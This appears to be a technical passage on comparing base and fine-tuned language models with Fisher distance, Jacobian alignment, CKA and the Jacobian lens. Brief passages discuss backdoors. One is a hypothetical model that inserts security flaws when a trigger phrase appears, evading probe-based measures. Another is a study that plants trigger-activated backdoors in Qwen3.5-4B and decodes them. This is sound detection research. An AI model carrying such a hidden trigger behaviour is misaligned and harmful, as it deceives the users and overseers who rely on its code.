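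For a model with 8 billion weights, $F$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate it. They mainly use it before or during training to find changes that would do little harm. Springer and colleagues argue that this use has limits because, under their assumptions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend an update towards weights that matter for safety, even if its first steps avoid them. They prove that the damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in training, so an estimate from the first few steps would miss most of it.

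Fisher alignment of output heads compares two tasks by the gradients each would produce in the head's weights. For one training example, this gradient is the outer product of two vectors: the activations $a$ that enter the head, and the error $e$, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) builds a Fisher matrix from these gradients for each task and takes the cosine similarity of the two matrices. The dot product of two gradients is $(a \cdot a')(e \cdot e')$, where the primes mark the second example, so the result depends on the errors as much as on the activations.

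Sweeney uses this to prove that tasks with identical representations can produce unrelated updates. Suppose two tasks use the same inputs and the same network, but the first has labels 1 and 2 and the second has labels 3 and 4. If the model gives each of a task's two labels a probability of 0.5, an error on the first task might be (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and an error on the second (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is zero, so every gradient from one task is at right angles to every gradient from the other, and the alignment is zero. The activations are the same for both tasks, so CKA is 1. Any measure that uses only the activations gives the same result for this pair as for two copies of the same task.

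The proof relies on the extreme case of tasks with no labels in common, but Sweeney found a similar effect in a language model with its full vocabulary. Sweeney kept the prompts fixed, changed only the words that stood for the labels, and tried to predict which source task would provide the best LoRA update for a target task. A measure based on activations picked the best source 20% of the time, the same as guessing, while an efficient estimate of Fisher alignment picked it 66.7% of the time. The two measures performed about equally well when the tasks had ordinary differences in subject area.

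This result describes the direction in which training would change the head, not how much fine-tuning has already changed the model. Two tasks can have an alignment of zero after updates too small to noticeably change any prediction, and two tasks with an alignment of 1 can both change the model's predictions drastically.

### Changes that do not reach the output

Fisher distance is zero whenever two models make the same predictions on the chosen texts, however different they are internally. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, similarly notes that the Fisher metric at the final layer counts two sets of activations as close if they lead to nearly identical predictions, even if they are far apart in ordinary distance. This is an advantage when the internal difference is only a change of coordinates.

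Fisher distance can miss internal changes that would affect the model's output only on inputs unlike the probe texts. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to insert a security flaw into its code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If none of the probe texts contains the phrase, the distance may be close to zero, and adding more texts without the phrase will not help.

An internal change can also be easier to detect than its effect on the output, as it was in the 33 narrowly fine-tuned models described in the first section. When Fisher distance is near zero but a measure of the activations shows a clear change, there are at least two possible explanations. The later layers may cancel the change on all inputs, or the probe texts may omit the inputs on which it affects the output. Testing the model on a wider range of texts can reveal such inputs, but no finite set of texts can rule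 them out.

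## Comparing sensitivity to small changes with Jacobian alignment

Two models can make the same predictions on every probe text and still respond differently to small changes in the text or their activations. Jacobian alignment measures this difference, but the term has no standard definition. Studies differ in which derivatives they take, whether they average them before comparing, and how they score the result. Here it means the cosine similarity of the two models' Jacobians at the same input. This definition doesn't specify which quantity to differentiate, or with respect to which variable.

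### Start and end points

| Derivative | What it describes | Does reparameterising hidden layers change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | Which small changes to the input affect the prediction | No |
| Hidden layer to output | How the later layers use that layer | Yes, if it changes that layer's coordinates |
| Layer to later layer | How the layers in between transform a small change | Yes, if it changes either layer's coordinates |
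| Weights to output | How a small weight update would affect the prediction | Yes, in general |

The Jacobian from input to output depends only on the function the network computes. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer leaves it unchanged, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) note in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*. In a language model, the derivative is usually taken with respect to the token embeddings. Rotating the residual stream rotates the embeddings too, so it changes this Jacobian, just as it would change one that starts at a hidden layer.

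If a change of coordinates multiplies a hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix $M$, the layer-to-output Jacobian $J$ becomes $JM^{-1}$, as Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. The two-coordinate layer in the first section had output weights of (2, 1), which are also its Jacobian to the output. Turning the layer by 90 degrees changed them to (−1, 2), which has a cosine of 0 with the original Jacobian. Stretching its first coordinate changed them to (0.2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.61 with the original. The network computes the same function in all three cases, so comparing hidden-layer Jacobians entry by entry requires shared coordinates, just as comparing subspaces by principal angles does.

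Derivatives with respect to weights have a similar problem. The function $f = abx$ is the same for $a = b = 1$ as for $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. At $x = 1$, its derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are (1, 1) in the first case and (0.1, 10) in the second, and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.71.

The Jacobian also depends on which output is differentiated. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on the input, it changes the Jacobian of the logits. Log-probabilities avoid this problem, but they give a token with a probability of one in a million as much weight as a likely one. Differentiating $2\sqrt{p_i}$ instead weights each token's contribution to $J^\top J$ by its probability, which makes $J^\top J$ the pullback Fisher metric. In a language model, a change at one token position can also affect later positions, so a study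 must state which positions it uses.

### Computing the cosine

The procedure is to run the same input through both models, take the derivative between the same two points, and calculate

$$\cos(J_1, J_2) = \frac{\langle J_1, J_2 \rangle}{\lVert J_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert J_2 \rVert_F}$$

where $\langle J_1, J_2 \rangle$ is the sum of products of matching entries. The result lies between −1 and 1. It ignores size, so a model whose every response has doubled still has a cosine of 1 with the original. Reporting the ratio $\lVert J_2 \rVert_F / \lVert J_1 \rVert_F$ as well makes such a change visible. A Jacobian also contains no information about the output's starting value. If fine-tuning added a constant to an output for every input, the cosine would be 1 although every output had changed.

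Computing the matrices takes a lot of memory and computation. A Jacobian between two layers of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, or 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, for a single input and pair of positions. The standard method is backpropagation, which works backward from a chosen combination of outputs to find its derivatives. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the full matrix takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each output coordinate, which is 4,096 backward passes here.

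Random vectors make this unnecessary. Let $v$ be a random vector with one entry per output coordinate, where the entries are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. One backward pass gives $J^\top v$, a list of only 4,096 numbers. Using the same $v$ for both models,

$$\langle J_1, J_2 \rangle = \mathbb{E}\left[(J_1^\top v) \cdot (J_2^\top v)\right]$$

The dot product on the right equals $v^\top J_1 J_2^\top v$, which is the trace of $J_1 J_2^\top v v^\top$. As we average over more vectors $v$, the average of $vv^\top$ approaches the identity matrix, so the average dot product approaches the trace of $J_1 J_2^\top$, which is the sum we want. The same vectors give the two norms, because $\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert J^\top v \rVert^2$. With 32 vectors, each model needs 32 backward passes instead of 4,096.

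The number of vectors needed depends on how many directions the Jacobian responds in. If $v$ has normally distributed entries, the estimate of $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ from one vector has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/D}$, where $D$ is the participation ratio of the squared singular values. If $D$ is 200, the error is 10% for one vector and 2% for 32. If $D$ is 2, the error is 100% for one vector and 18% for 32. Small values of $D$ are plausible in language models because *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) found that their responses lie in extremely low-dimensional subspaces, using a version of the Jacobian that treats some nonlinear terms as constants. Using the same $v$ for both models helps because some of the error cancels in the cosine. For example, the estimated cosine between two identical Jacobians is exactly 1 for any shared vectors.

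Residual connections can make the cosine high even when the layers' contributions in two models are unrelated. Because the layers add to the residual stream, the Jacobian at a single token position from one point in the stream to a later one is the identity matrix plus the contributions of the layers in between. Suppose the width is 4,096 and the total contribution in each model has a norm of 32. The identity has a norm of 64, so if the two contributions are unrelated, the cosine is still about $4096/(4096 + 1024) = 0.8$. Using $J^\top v - v$ in place of $J^\top v$ subtracts the identity and removes this effect.

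### Averaging over inputs

A study needs many inputs, and the result can depend on whether it averages the gradients first or compares them first. Suppose a model has one output, and its gradient is (1, 0) at input A and (0, 1) at input B. Fine-tuning swaps the two gradients. At each input, the old and new gradients are at right angles, so the per-input cosine is 0. But the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5) both before and after fine-tuning, so the cosine of the averages is 1.

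Averaging can also hide a complete reversal on a few inputs. If the model has the same Jacobian at every input, and fine-tuning reverses its sign at one input in 100, the average Jacobian shrinks by 2% and keeps its direction. The cosine of the averages is again 1, although the cosine at the affected input is −1. The mean of the per-input cosines is 0.98, so it helps to report a few of their percentiles as well, as with Fisher distance.

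Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. They computed Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four language models, on prompts that included encyclopedia articles, Python code, mathematics and news. The leading singular values of the average differed visibly from those of the individual matrices.

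To measure how much fine-tuning changed a model's sensitivity, it is better to compute the cosine between the original and fine-tuned models' Jacobians at each input, then average the cosines rather than the Jacobians. The average Jacobian is suited to measuring the average effect of adding the same small vector to the activations in every context.

### Tokens, ripples and flat regions

A derivative describes infinitesimal changes, but text changes by whole tokens. The gradient at a token's embedding describes points between tokens, which the model never receives as input. Like the pullback metric in Cavanagh and colleagues' study, it can poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole token. One solution is to differentiate with respect to a hidden layer's activations, which do vary continuously. Another is to edit the text, for example by replacing one word with a synonym, and compare how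 the two models' output probabilities change.

Gradients can also be much noisier than the function itself. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of $g$ swings between −9 and 11 and is negative for about 47% of inputs. With one input and one output, the cosine is the sign of the product of the slopes, so it jumps between 1 and −1 even though the functions are nearly the same. Averaging each model's gradients over small random shifts around an input, with the same shifts for both models, smooths out these ripples. The measure then depends on the size of the shifts, and a result that holds for only one size is suspect.

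The opposite problem arises where the output barely responds at all. When a model gives a token a probability of 0.9999, the derivative of that probability with respect to the token's logit is only 0.0001. The cosine divides by the Jacobian's size, so rounding errors can determine the direction of a nearly zero gradient, and the cosine is undefined if the gradient is exactly zero. This matters for fine-tuning because it often makes a model more confident. Using log-probabilities reduces the problem for unlikely tokens, but the log-probability of a near-certain token is flat too. A more general remedy is to sum the dot products over all inputs and divide once:

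$$\frac{\sum_x \langle J_1(x), J_2(x) \rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_x \lVert J_1(x) \rVert_F^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x \lVert J_2(x) \rVert_F^2}}$$

Inputs with tiny gradients then have little effect on the score. The score still compares the models input by input, so it is 0 in the swapped example. But a few inputs with very large gradients can dominate it.

### Jacobian matching

Researchers compared Jacobians in order to train networks before they used them to diagnose changes. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" by matching its outputs. Several studies added a penalty for differences between their Jacobians, and Srinivas and Fleuret showed that this is closely related to matching outputs on noisy inputs. Let $T$ and $S$ be the two networks' outputs, and let $\xi$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each input coordinate. For small noise,

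$$\mathbb{E}\lVert T(x+\xi) - S(x+\xi) \rVert^2 \approx \lVert T(x) - S(x) \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J_T - J_S \rVert_F^2$$

The noise shifts the difference in outputs by approximately $(J_T - J_S)\xi$. This shift is zero on average, so it adds only its average squared length to the average squared difference. The formula leaves out a curvature term, which is zero if both networks are linear near $x$ or their outputs agree at $x$.

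This result lets us compare two models' Jacobians using only forward passes, without computing derivatives. If the models agree on the original inputs but not on slightly perturbed ones, their Jacobians differ. Unlike the cosine, this comparison also detects a change in the size of the response.

In experiments on standard image datasets, Srinivas and Fleuret found that Jacobian penalties improved distillation, robustness to noise, and transfer to new tasks. To save computation, they used the gradient of a single output, either the correct class or the one with the highest score. The same shortcut works for language models, for example with the log-probability of one token, but it measures only one row of the Jacobian.

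### Metric similarity analysis

*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, March 2026) proposed metric similarity analysis, which compares sensitivity without requiring shared coordinates. It uses the Jacobian $J$ from the input to a hidden layer to compute the pullback metric $G = J^\top J$. Like the pullback Fisher metric, $G$ assigns a length to a small change. For a small input change $v$, $v^\top G v$ is the squared distance that the activations move. The metric doesn't record where in the layer the response appears, so rotating the layer by $Q$ leaves $G$ unchanged, since $(QJ)^\top QJ = J^\top J$. The cosine between $J$ and $QJ$, however, would be 0 for a 90-degree rotation of a two-coordinate layer.

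To compare two networks at an input, take the ratio $v^\top G v / v^\top G' v$, which says how much more the first network responds to direction $v$ than the second does. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ be its largest and smallest values over all directions (the extreme generalised eigenvalues of the two matrices). The spectral-ratio distance is

$$d(G, G') = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

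The distance is 0 when one network's responses are a constant multiple of the other's, and it approaches 1 when the ratio of their sensitivities varies greatly between directions. The last step averages this distance over inputs. Suppose $G$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 at input A, and 1 and 4 at input B. If fine-tuning swaps the two matrices, the ratio at each input ranges from 1/4 to 4, and the distance is $1 - \sqrt{1/16} = 0.75$. Averaging the metrics over inputs before comparing them would give both models a diagonal matrix with entries 2.5 and 2.5, and the distance would be 0.

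The measure $d$ is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. When two metrics are compared through a third, the product of the largest ratios from the two steps is at least the largest ratio between the original two metrics, and the product of the smallest ratios is at most the smallest. The logarithm of $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ therefore obeys the triangle inequality, and so does $d$, because it is an increasing, concave function of that logarithm.

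Metric similarity analysis can detect differences that activation-based measures miss. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared networks trained in the "rich" regime, where hidden layers learn new features, with "lazy" ones, whose hidden features change little from their random starting values. Common measures gave the two kinds high similarity scores, but metric similarity analysis distinguished them. It can also give a perfect similarity score where other measures don't. Rolling up a flat sheet doesn't change distances along its surface, so the flat and rolled sheets have perfect metric similarity, but their CKA and Procrustes scores show a difference.

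The spectral ratio depends only on the two most extreme directions, however many directions there are in total. If the layer does not respond to some input direction in one model and responds to it slightly in the other, the distance is close to 1. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino reduce this risk by assuming that the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface and measuring sensitivity only along it. Such a surface is much harder to specify for ordinary text than for images that vary by, say, an angle and a position.

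Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) tested several ways of comparing pullback metrics in *Beyond Activation Alignment*. They trained small image networks separately and tried to match each layer of one to the corresponding layer of another. They restricted the input changes to a fixed number of directions, which came from principal components in the results below.

| Method | Correct matches with 16 directions | Correct matches with 128 directions |
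|---|---|---|
| Average the metrics over inputs, then compare | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Compare at each input using all the ratios, then average | 83.2% | 56.9% |
| Compare at each input using the spectral ratio, then average | 39.9% | 31.5% |

Averaging first reached 93.8% with 768 directions, about the same as linear CKA's 94.4%. So averaging first can work better for recognising a layer, perhaps because the metric at a single input has almost no response in many directions, which makes ratios there unreliable. But layer matching favours a stable summary of each layer, which is a different goal from detecting changes at particular inputs.

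Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also point out that measures built on these Jacobians don't change when a group of activations is shifted by a constant amount, which is how Davari and colleagues drove CKA towards zero. The shift leaves the activations' derivatives with respect to the input unchanged.

### The Jacobian lens

The most widely used averaged Jacobian in language models is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. It translates activations in the middle of a network into words. For layer $\ell$, the lens is the matrix

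$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,p}\left[\sum_{p' \geq p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,p}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, and $L$ is the last layer. The matrix sums the effects of a small change on the current position and all later ones, then averages over positions and texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the final normalisation and output head gives a ranking of tokens. In the other direction, multiplying a token's output weights $u_t$ by $J_\ell^\top$ gives a vector $v_t$ at layer $\ell$. Adding a small multiple of $v_t$ raises the token's score faster, on average, than any other change of the same size.

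Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions still have an effect after averaging. The length of $J_\ell v$ is the product of the average size of the response to $v$, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. A direction that strongly raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has no effect on the lens. The lens is therefore poorly suited to detecting fine-tuning that changes a model's responses in only a few contexts.

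Murphy and Brostow used the lens to compare 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The models have different widths and coordinates, so their matrices are not comparable. Murphy and Brostow therefore calculated $v_t$ for 1,456 common words in each model and used debiased CKA to test whether these vectors were arranged in the same way across models.

| What represents each word | Average CKA between models of different families |
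|---|---|
| Lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| Lens vectors in late layers | 0.78 |
| Output weights alone ("static unembeddings") | 0.64 |
| Average activations in late layers | 0.76 |
| Lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

The comparison with output weights matters because the residual stream carries those weights back to earlier layers even in an untrained network. When Murphy and Brostow reset the layers of ten models to random weights but kept the trained output heads, CKA was still 0.57. Most of the 0.78 score can therefore be reached without trained layers, though training them clearly raises it.

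The lens vectors also affect the models' behaviour. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models using 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding a transferred vector in the late layers changed the scores of unrelated words in much the same pattern as adding the receiving model's own vector, with a rank correlation of 0.72. With the best unrestricted linear map, the correlation was 0.78. They also steered each model with its own vectors and compared the side effects across model families. The correlations were 0.44 to 0.51 for lens vectors, lower than the 0.62 to 0.68 for average activations. High CKA between lens vectors therefore doesn't mean that interventions have the same effects in both models.

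These angles between lens vectors are meaningful only if the layer's coordinates are fixed up to rotation, and Murphy and Brostow argue that normalisation layers ensure this. They also provide a measure that doesn't depend on this argument, $v_s^\top C v_t$, where $C$ is the covariance of the layer's activations. This is the covariance between the lens's predicted scores for words $s$ and $t$. It stays the same when the layer is reparameterised, because the changes to $v_s$, $v_t$ and $C$ cancel. CKA between models was 0.91 with this measure, compared with 0.58 when output weights replaced the lens vectors.

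### Applications to fine-tuned models

No published study seems to score the similarity between a base model's Jacobians and those of its fine-tuned version. The cross-family results are a poor substitute, because Murphy and Brostow's main tests used only models without later instruction training. Several studies come close, but they either use one version's Jacobians for both versions or describe the changes without a similarity score.

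Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They decoded the differences in weights and activations between the two versions into words. Their best method took the main directions of the weight changes and decoded them with a refined lens, a single matrix built by grouping activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobians within each, and combining the averages. In 11 of 12 settings, the method's top ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. All the lenses came from the base model, so they need fitting only once, but the method does not test whether fine-tuning changed the Jacobians.

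*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) likewise fitted a lens to the base version of Olmo-3-7B and applied it to three later training stages without refitting. Reusing the lens is reasonable if the model's later layers still respond to small changes in roughly the same way. Fitting a lens to each version and comparing the matrices would test this, though only on average over contexts.

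In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) tracked the pullback metric of small networks while the networks learned logical functions of two angles. Training stretched the representation near the boundaries between classes and compressed it elsewhere. These networks learned from scratch, but comparing Jacobians could reveal this kind of change after fine-tuning too.

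The Jacobian with respect to the weights can be used more directly to predict the side effects of fine-tuning before it happens. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that training on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs if its outputs on both sets depend on the same directions in weight space.

The argument is simplest for a model that is linear in its weights. Stack the weight Jacobians for the fine-tuning examples into a matrix $J_S$, and let $r$ be the list of changes in output that those examples require. The weight change $\Delta$ must satisfy $J_S \Delta = r$, so its length is at least $\lVert r \rVert / \sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J_S$. Gradient descent moves the weights only within the span of the rows of $J_S$. Now let $K$ be the average of $J_x^\top J_x$ over the other inputs,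 so that the average squared change in their outputs is $\Delta^\top K \Delta$. If $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ within that span, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \geq \gamma^2 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \geq \frac{\gamma^2 \lVert r \rVert^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

For example, suppose a model with two weights computes $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and fine-tuning must raise its output at (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent adds 1 to the first weight. The output at (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, and the square of this change, 0.36, equals the lower bound. At (0, 1), the overlap is zero and the output stays the same.

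Awasthi and colleagues extend the bound, up to a constant factor, to nonlinear models whose Jacobians change little during training. In experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, the overlap predicted the unintended changes, but the distance between inputs did not. Penalising large weight changes did not solve the problem, because even the smallest update that fits the examples has to change the weights along the shared directions.

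The bound assumes squared error, few examples and small weight changes. It also weakens as examples are added, because $\gamma^2$ is determined by the direction with the least overlap. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so even a few examples can involve very many directions, some of which probably have almost no overlap with other inputs. The bound would then be close to zero and would not indicate how large the side effects are.

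## Four changes to one small network, and why no measure is canonical

Even in a network with two features and four inputs, small enough to work through by hand, any two of the four measures disagree about some change to the network. These disagreements would matter less if one measure were canonical, meaning the only mathematically reasonable choice. Picozzi argues that the Fisher geometry of output probabilities is canonical.

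### The network and the changes

The input is a pair of numbers $(u_1, u_2)$, and the probe set contains all four combinations of $u_1 = \pm 10$ and $u_2 = \pm 1$. The hidden layer has two features, which copy the two inputs. The network chooses between two answers. Its logit, the first answer's score minus the second's, is $2u_2$, so the first answer has a probability of 0.88 when $u_2 = 1$ and 0.12 when $u_2 = -1$. The first feature has 100 times the variance of the second, but its readout weight is zero.

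The table shows how each measure responds to four possible effects of fine-tuning.

| Change | CKA | Angle between top components | Fisher distance | Cosine of input-to-logit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0° | 0 | 1 |
| Rotate the features by 90° and adjust the readout | 1 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Shrink the unread first feature a hundredfold | 0.02 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Flip the sign of the second feature and keep the readout | 1 | 0° | 1.73 | −1 |
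| Add $0.1(u_1^2 - 100)$ to the logit after the hidden layer | 1 | 0° | 0 | 0.71 |

The rotation turns the features into $(-u_2, u_1)$ and the readout weights from (0, 2) into (−2, 0), so the logit is still $2u_2$ for every input. Fisher distance and the gradient of the logit with respect to the input therefore stay the same. The dot products between the inputs' feature vectors also stay the same, which keeps CKA at 1. But the high-variance direction has moved from the first axis to the second, so the principal angle is 90°.

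Shrinking the first feature also leaves the logit at $2u_2$ everywhere, because nothing reads that feature. The feature's values fall from ±10 to ±0.1, which makes the second feature the top component and again gives an angle of 90°. For CKA, $X^\top X$ has 400 and 4 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 0.04 and 4, $X^\top Y$ has 4 and 4, and all the other entries are zero:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{4^2 + 4^2}{\sqrt{400^2 + 4^2}\,\sqrt{0.04^2 + 4^2}} \approx \frac{32}{1600} = 0.02$$

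The score is so low because the two features are uncorrelated, and the base model's similarity matrix depends almost entirely on the first while the fine-tuned model's depends almost entirely on the second. Procrustes distance, with both matrices scaled to unit size, is 1.27 out of a maximum of 1.41. CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps, so it would show no change.

Flipping the second feature reverses every prediction. The first answer's probability goes from 0.88 to 0.12 or from 0.12 to 0.88, so the sum of the square roots is $2\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12} \approx 0.65$, and the Fisher distance is 1.73. The distance would reach its maximum, $\pi$, only if both models were certain of opposite answers. The gradient goes from (0, 2) to (0, −2). CKA and the principal angle show no change, even though every prediction has reversed, because the flip is a reflection, which preserves all the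 dot products, and it leaves the top component where it was. Subtracting $X$ from $Y$ entry by entry would reveal the flip.

The added term is zero at all four probe inputs, since $10^2 - 100 = 0$, so the features and predictions are the same as before. But the term's slope with respect to $u_1$ is $0.2u_1$, or ±2, so the gradient is now (2, 2) or (−2, 2), at 45 degrees to the original. Replacing 0.1 with 1 would lower the cosine to 0.10 and leave Fisher distance at zero.

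CKA and the principal angle differ only on the rotation, and Fisher distance and the gradient cosine differ only on the added term. The other four pairs differ on two or more of the changes. The gradient cosine also depends on where the gradient starts. When the gradient of the logit is taken with respect to the hidden layer, the cosines for the four changes are 0, 1, 1 and 0.71. This gradient changes when the coordinates rotate but not when the second feature flips, because the flip happens before the hidden layer.

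### Picozzi's argument

Chentsov's theorem shows that the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that is invariant under sufficient statistics. Picozzi adds that a language model's behaviour completely determines this output geometry, since it depends only on the predicted probabilities. Behaviour does not determine the geometry of hidden activations, because their coordinates can change without changing the predictions, as they do in the rotation and the shrinkage. Fisher distance is zero for both, which is the right result for someone who only wants to know whether the predictions changed.

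To test whether the language a model learns determines its output geometry, Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally predictable, but differed in which tokens tended to follow which contexts. Switching languages recovered more than 99% of the squared difference in geometry built into the pair, while switching architectures within a language barely changed the geometry.

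This result follows closely from how the output geometry is defined. The geometry is a function of the output probabilities, and a network that has learned a language reproduces that language's probabilities. The experiment confirms that different architectures learned the languages, but it gives no independent reason to compare outputs rather than activations.

### What Chentsov's theorem leaves open

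The theorem concerns the distance between two predictions, but comparing two models requires many predictions, and the theorem does not determine which prompts to use or how to weight them. In the small network, the added term produces a Fisher distance of zero on the original probe set. At $u_1 = \pm 5$, however, it lowers the logit by 7.5, and the average Fisher distance over the four inputs with $u_1 = \pm 5$ and $u_2 = \pm 1$ is 1.50. If these inputs make up a fraction $w$ of the probe set and the original inputs make up the rest, the average is $1.50w$. A researcher could therefore obtain any value from 0 to 1.50 for the same two networks with the same canonical metric.

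Picozzi uses three sets of prompts: openings of encyclopedia sentences, sentences built from templates, and questions whose next token is a fact. The correlation between the models' shared geometry and a separate measure of sentence meaning was highest on the factual prompts, at 0.44. The choice of prompts therefore affects what the geometry appears to represent, even with the same metric.

The analyst must also choose what counts as an outcome. Picozzi compares probabilities over tokens in some analyses, over the first byte of the following text in others, and over 64 groups of words with similar meanings, plus a remainder, in still others. If fine-tuning moves probability from a word to its synonym, comparing tokens captures all of the change, while comparing word groups may capture none. The Fisher metric is unique for a given list of outcomes, but its uniqueness gives no reason to choose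 one list over another.

A change that has no effect on outputs now can still matter later. Suppose someone trains the small network further on a task whose answer depends on $u_1$. Gradient descent updates the readout weight in proportion to the feature's value, and the logit changes by that update times the feature's value. Shrinking the feature a hundredfold therefore makes the network learn the new task 10,000 times more slowly at first. The Fisher distance between the original and shrunken networks is zero on every input, but the same further training would soon make them behave very differently.

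Transformers have the same property. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) considers pairs of matrices inside a sub-layer, such as the query and key matrices in attention, where multiplying one by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. The first matrix becomes $c$ times larger and its gradient $c$ times smaller, so under plain gradient descent its relative rate of change falls by a factor of $c^2$. The other matrix's relative rate rises by the same factor. Normalisation does not prevent this, because it acts on the sub-layer's input and not on the relative scale of the two matrices. The paper concludes that no standard optimiser is invariant to such rescaling. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model in several stages may therefore care about internal differences that no measure of current behaviour detects.

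Finally, the theorem does not apply directly to hidden layers, because activations are not probabilities. The pullback Fisher metric extends the output geometry backward, but it assigns zero length to any change that doesn't affect the output, such as a change to the first feature here. To find the intervention that achieves some effect with the least disturbance, Picozzi has to invert the metric, which is impossible when some directions have zero length, so he adds a small multiple of a second metric. If this second metric is transformed along with the coordinates, the best intervention transforms with them, to within rounding error. But resetting it to the ordinary dot product after a change of coordinates changes the best intervention substantially. The experiments use the ordinary dot product in each model's own coordinates, which brings back part of the arbitrary choice that the output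 geometry was meant to remove.

### Which coordinate changes a transformer allows

Picozzi treats every invertible linear map of a hidden layer as an arbitrary change of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow argue that in a transformer's residual stream, normalisation rules out nearly all of these maps except rotations.

For example, suppose the small network applies RMSNorm to its features before the readout, and the readout weight is large enough to keep the logits at ±2 on the probe set. Shrinking the first feature makes all four feature vectors exactly ten times shorter. Normalisation then makes the second feature ten times larger, so dividing the readout weight by ten restores the original logits. This works only because the four vectors have equal lengths. At the input (5, 1), the original network has a logit of 3.94 and the modified one has 2.01.

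Murphy and Brostow prove the general result. Let $n(h)$ be the normalised activations, and suppose that some matrix $T$ in the next layer's weights could compensate for a change of coordinates $M$, so that $n(Mh) = T\,n(h)$ for every $h$. Since normalisation changes only a vector's length, $Mh$ and $Th$ must point the same way, so $M^{-1}T$ must turn every vector into a multiple of itself. Only a multiple of the identity matrix does that, so $M$ changes all lengths by the same factor and is therefore a rotation combined with a uniform scaling.

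The two positions are compatible because they differ over what may undo the change. Picozzi allows any downstream compensation, including an extra step that applies $M^{-1}$ before the normalisation. Murphy and Brostow allow only new values for the network's existing weights. Fine-tuning normally changes weights without adding such a step, so the narrower set is the relevant one for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. This supports CKA's main design choice, which is to register uneven stretches. In an RMSNorm model's residual stream, such a stretch is more than a relabelling, and a measure that ignored it would miss a real change.

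The layers of a transformer also can't rotate independently. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the freedom in the residual stream as one scaling factor and one rotation for the whole network, and *ARO* (2026) also finds a single shared rotation. To test whether a measured rotation is only a relabelling, one can estimate the best Procrustes rotation at one layer and apply it at another. If fine-tuning only relabelled the stream, the same rotation will fit both layers.

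The number of coordinates can also change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that the rotation can be a rectangular matrix, which embeds the residual stream in a wider one without changing the function the network computes. This doesn't affect CKA, but principal angles require both models to have the same width.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this freedom is narrower still when the learned gains that follow normalisation are kept separate instead of merged into the next weights. A rotation that mixes two coordinates with different gains then changes the result, so the only freedom left is to reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. In five public models, Sweeney found no two coordinates with the same gains at every normalisation step.

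The table summarises these results. In practice, scaling the residual stream uniformly also leaves the network's output almost unchanged, because normalisation cancels the scaling except for the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero.

| Part of the transformer | Changes that the existing weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains in place | Reordering coordinates and flipping any of their signs |
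| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains merged | Any rotation |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains in place | Reordering coordinates and flipping all the signs together |
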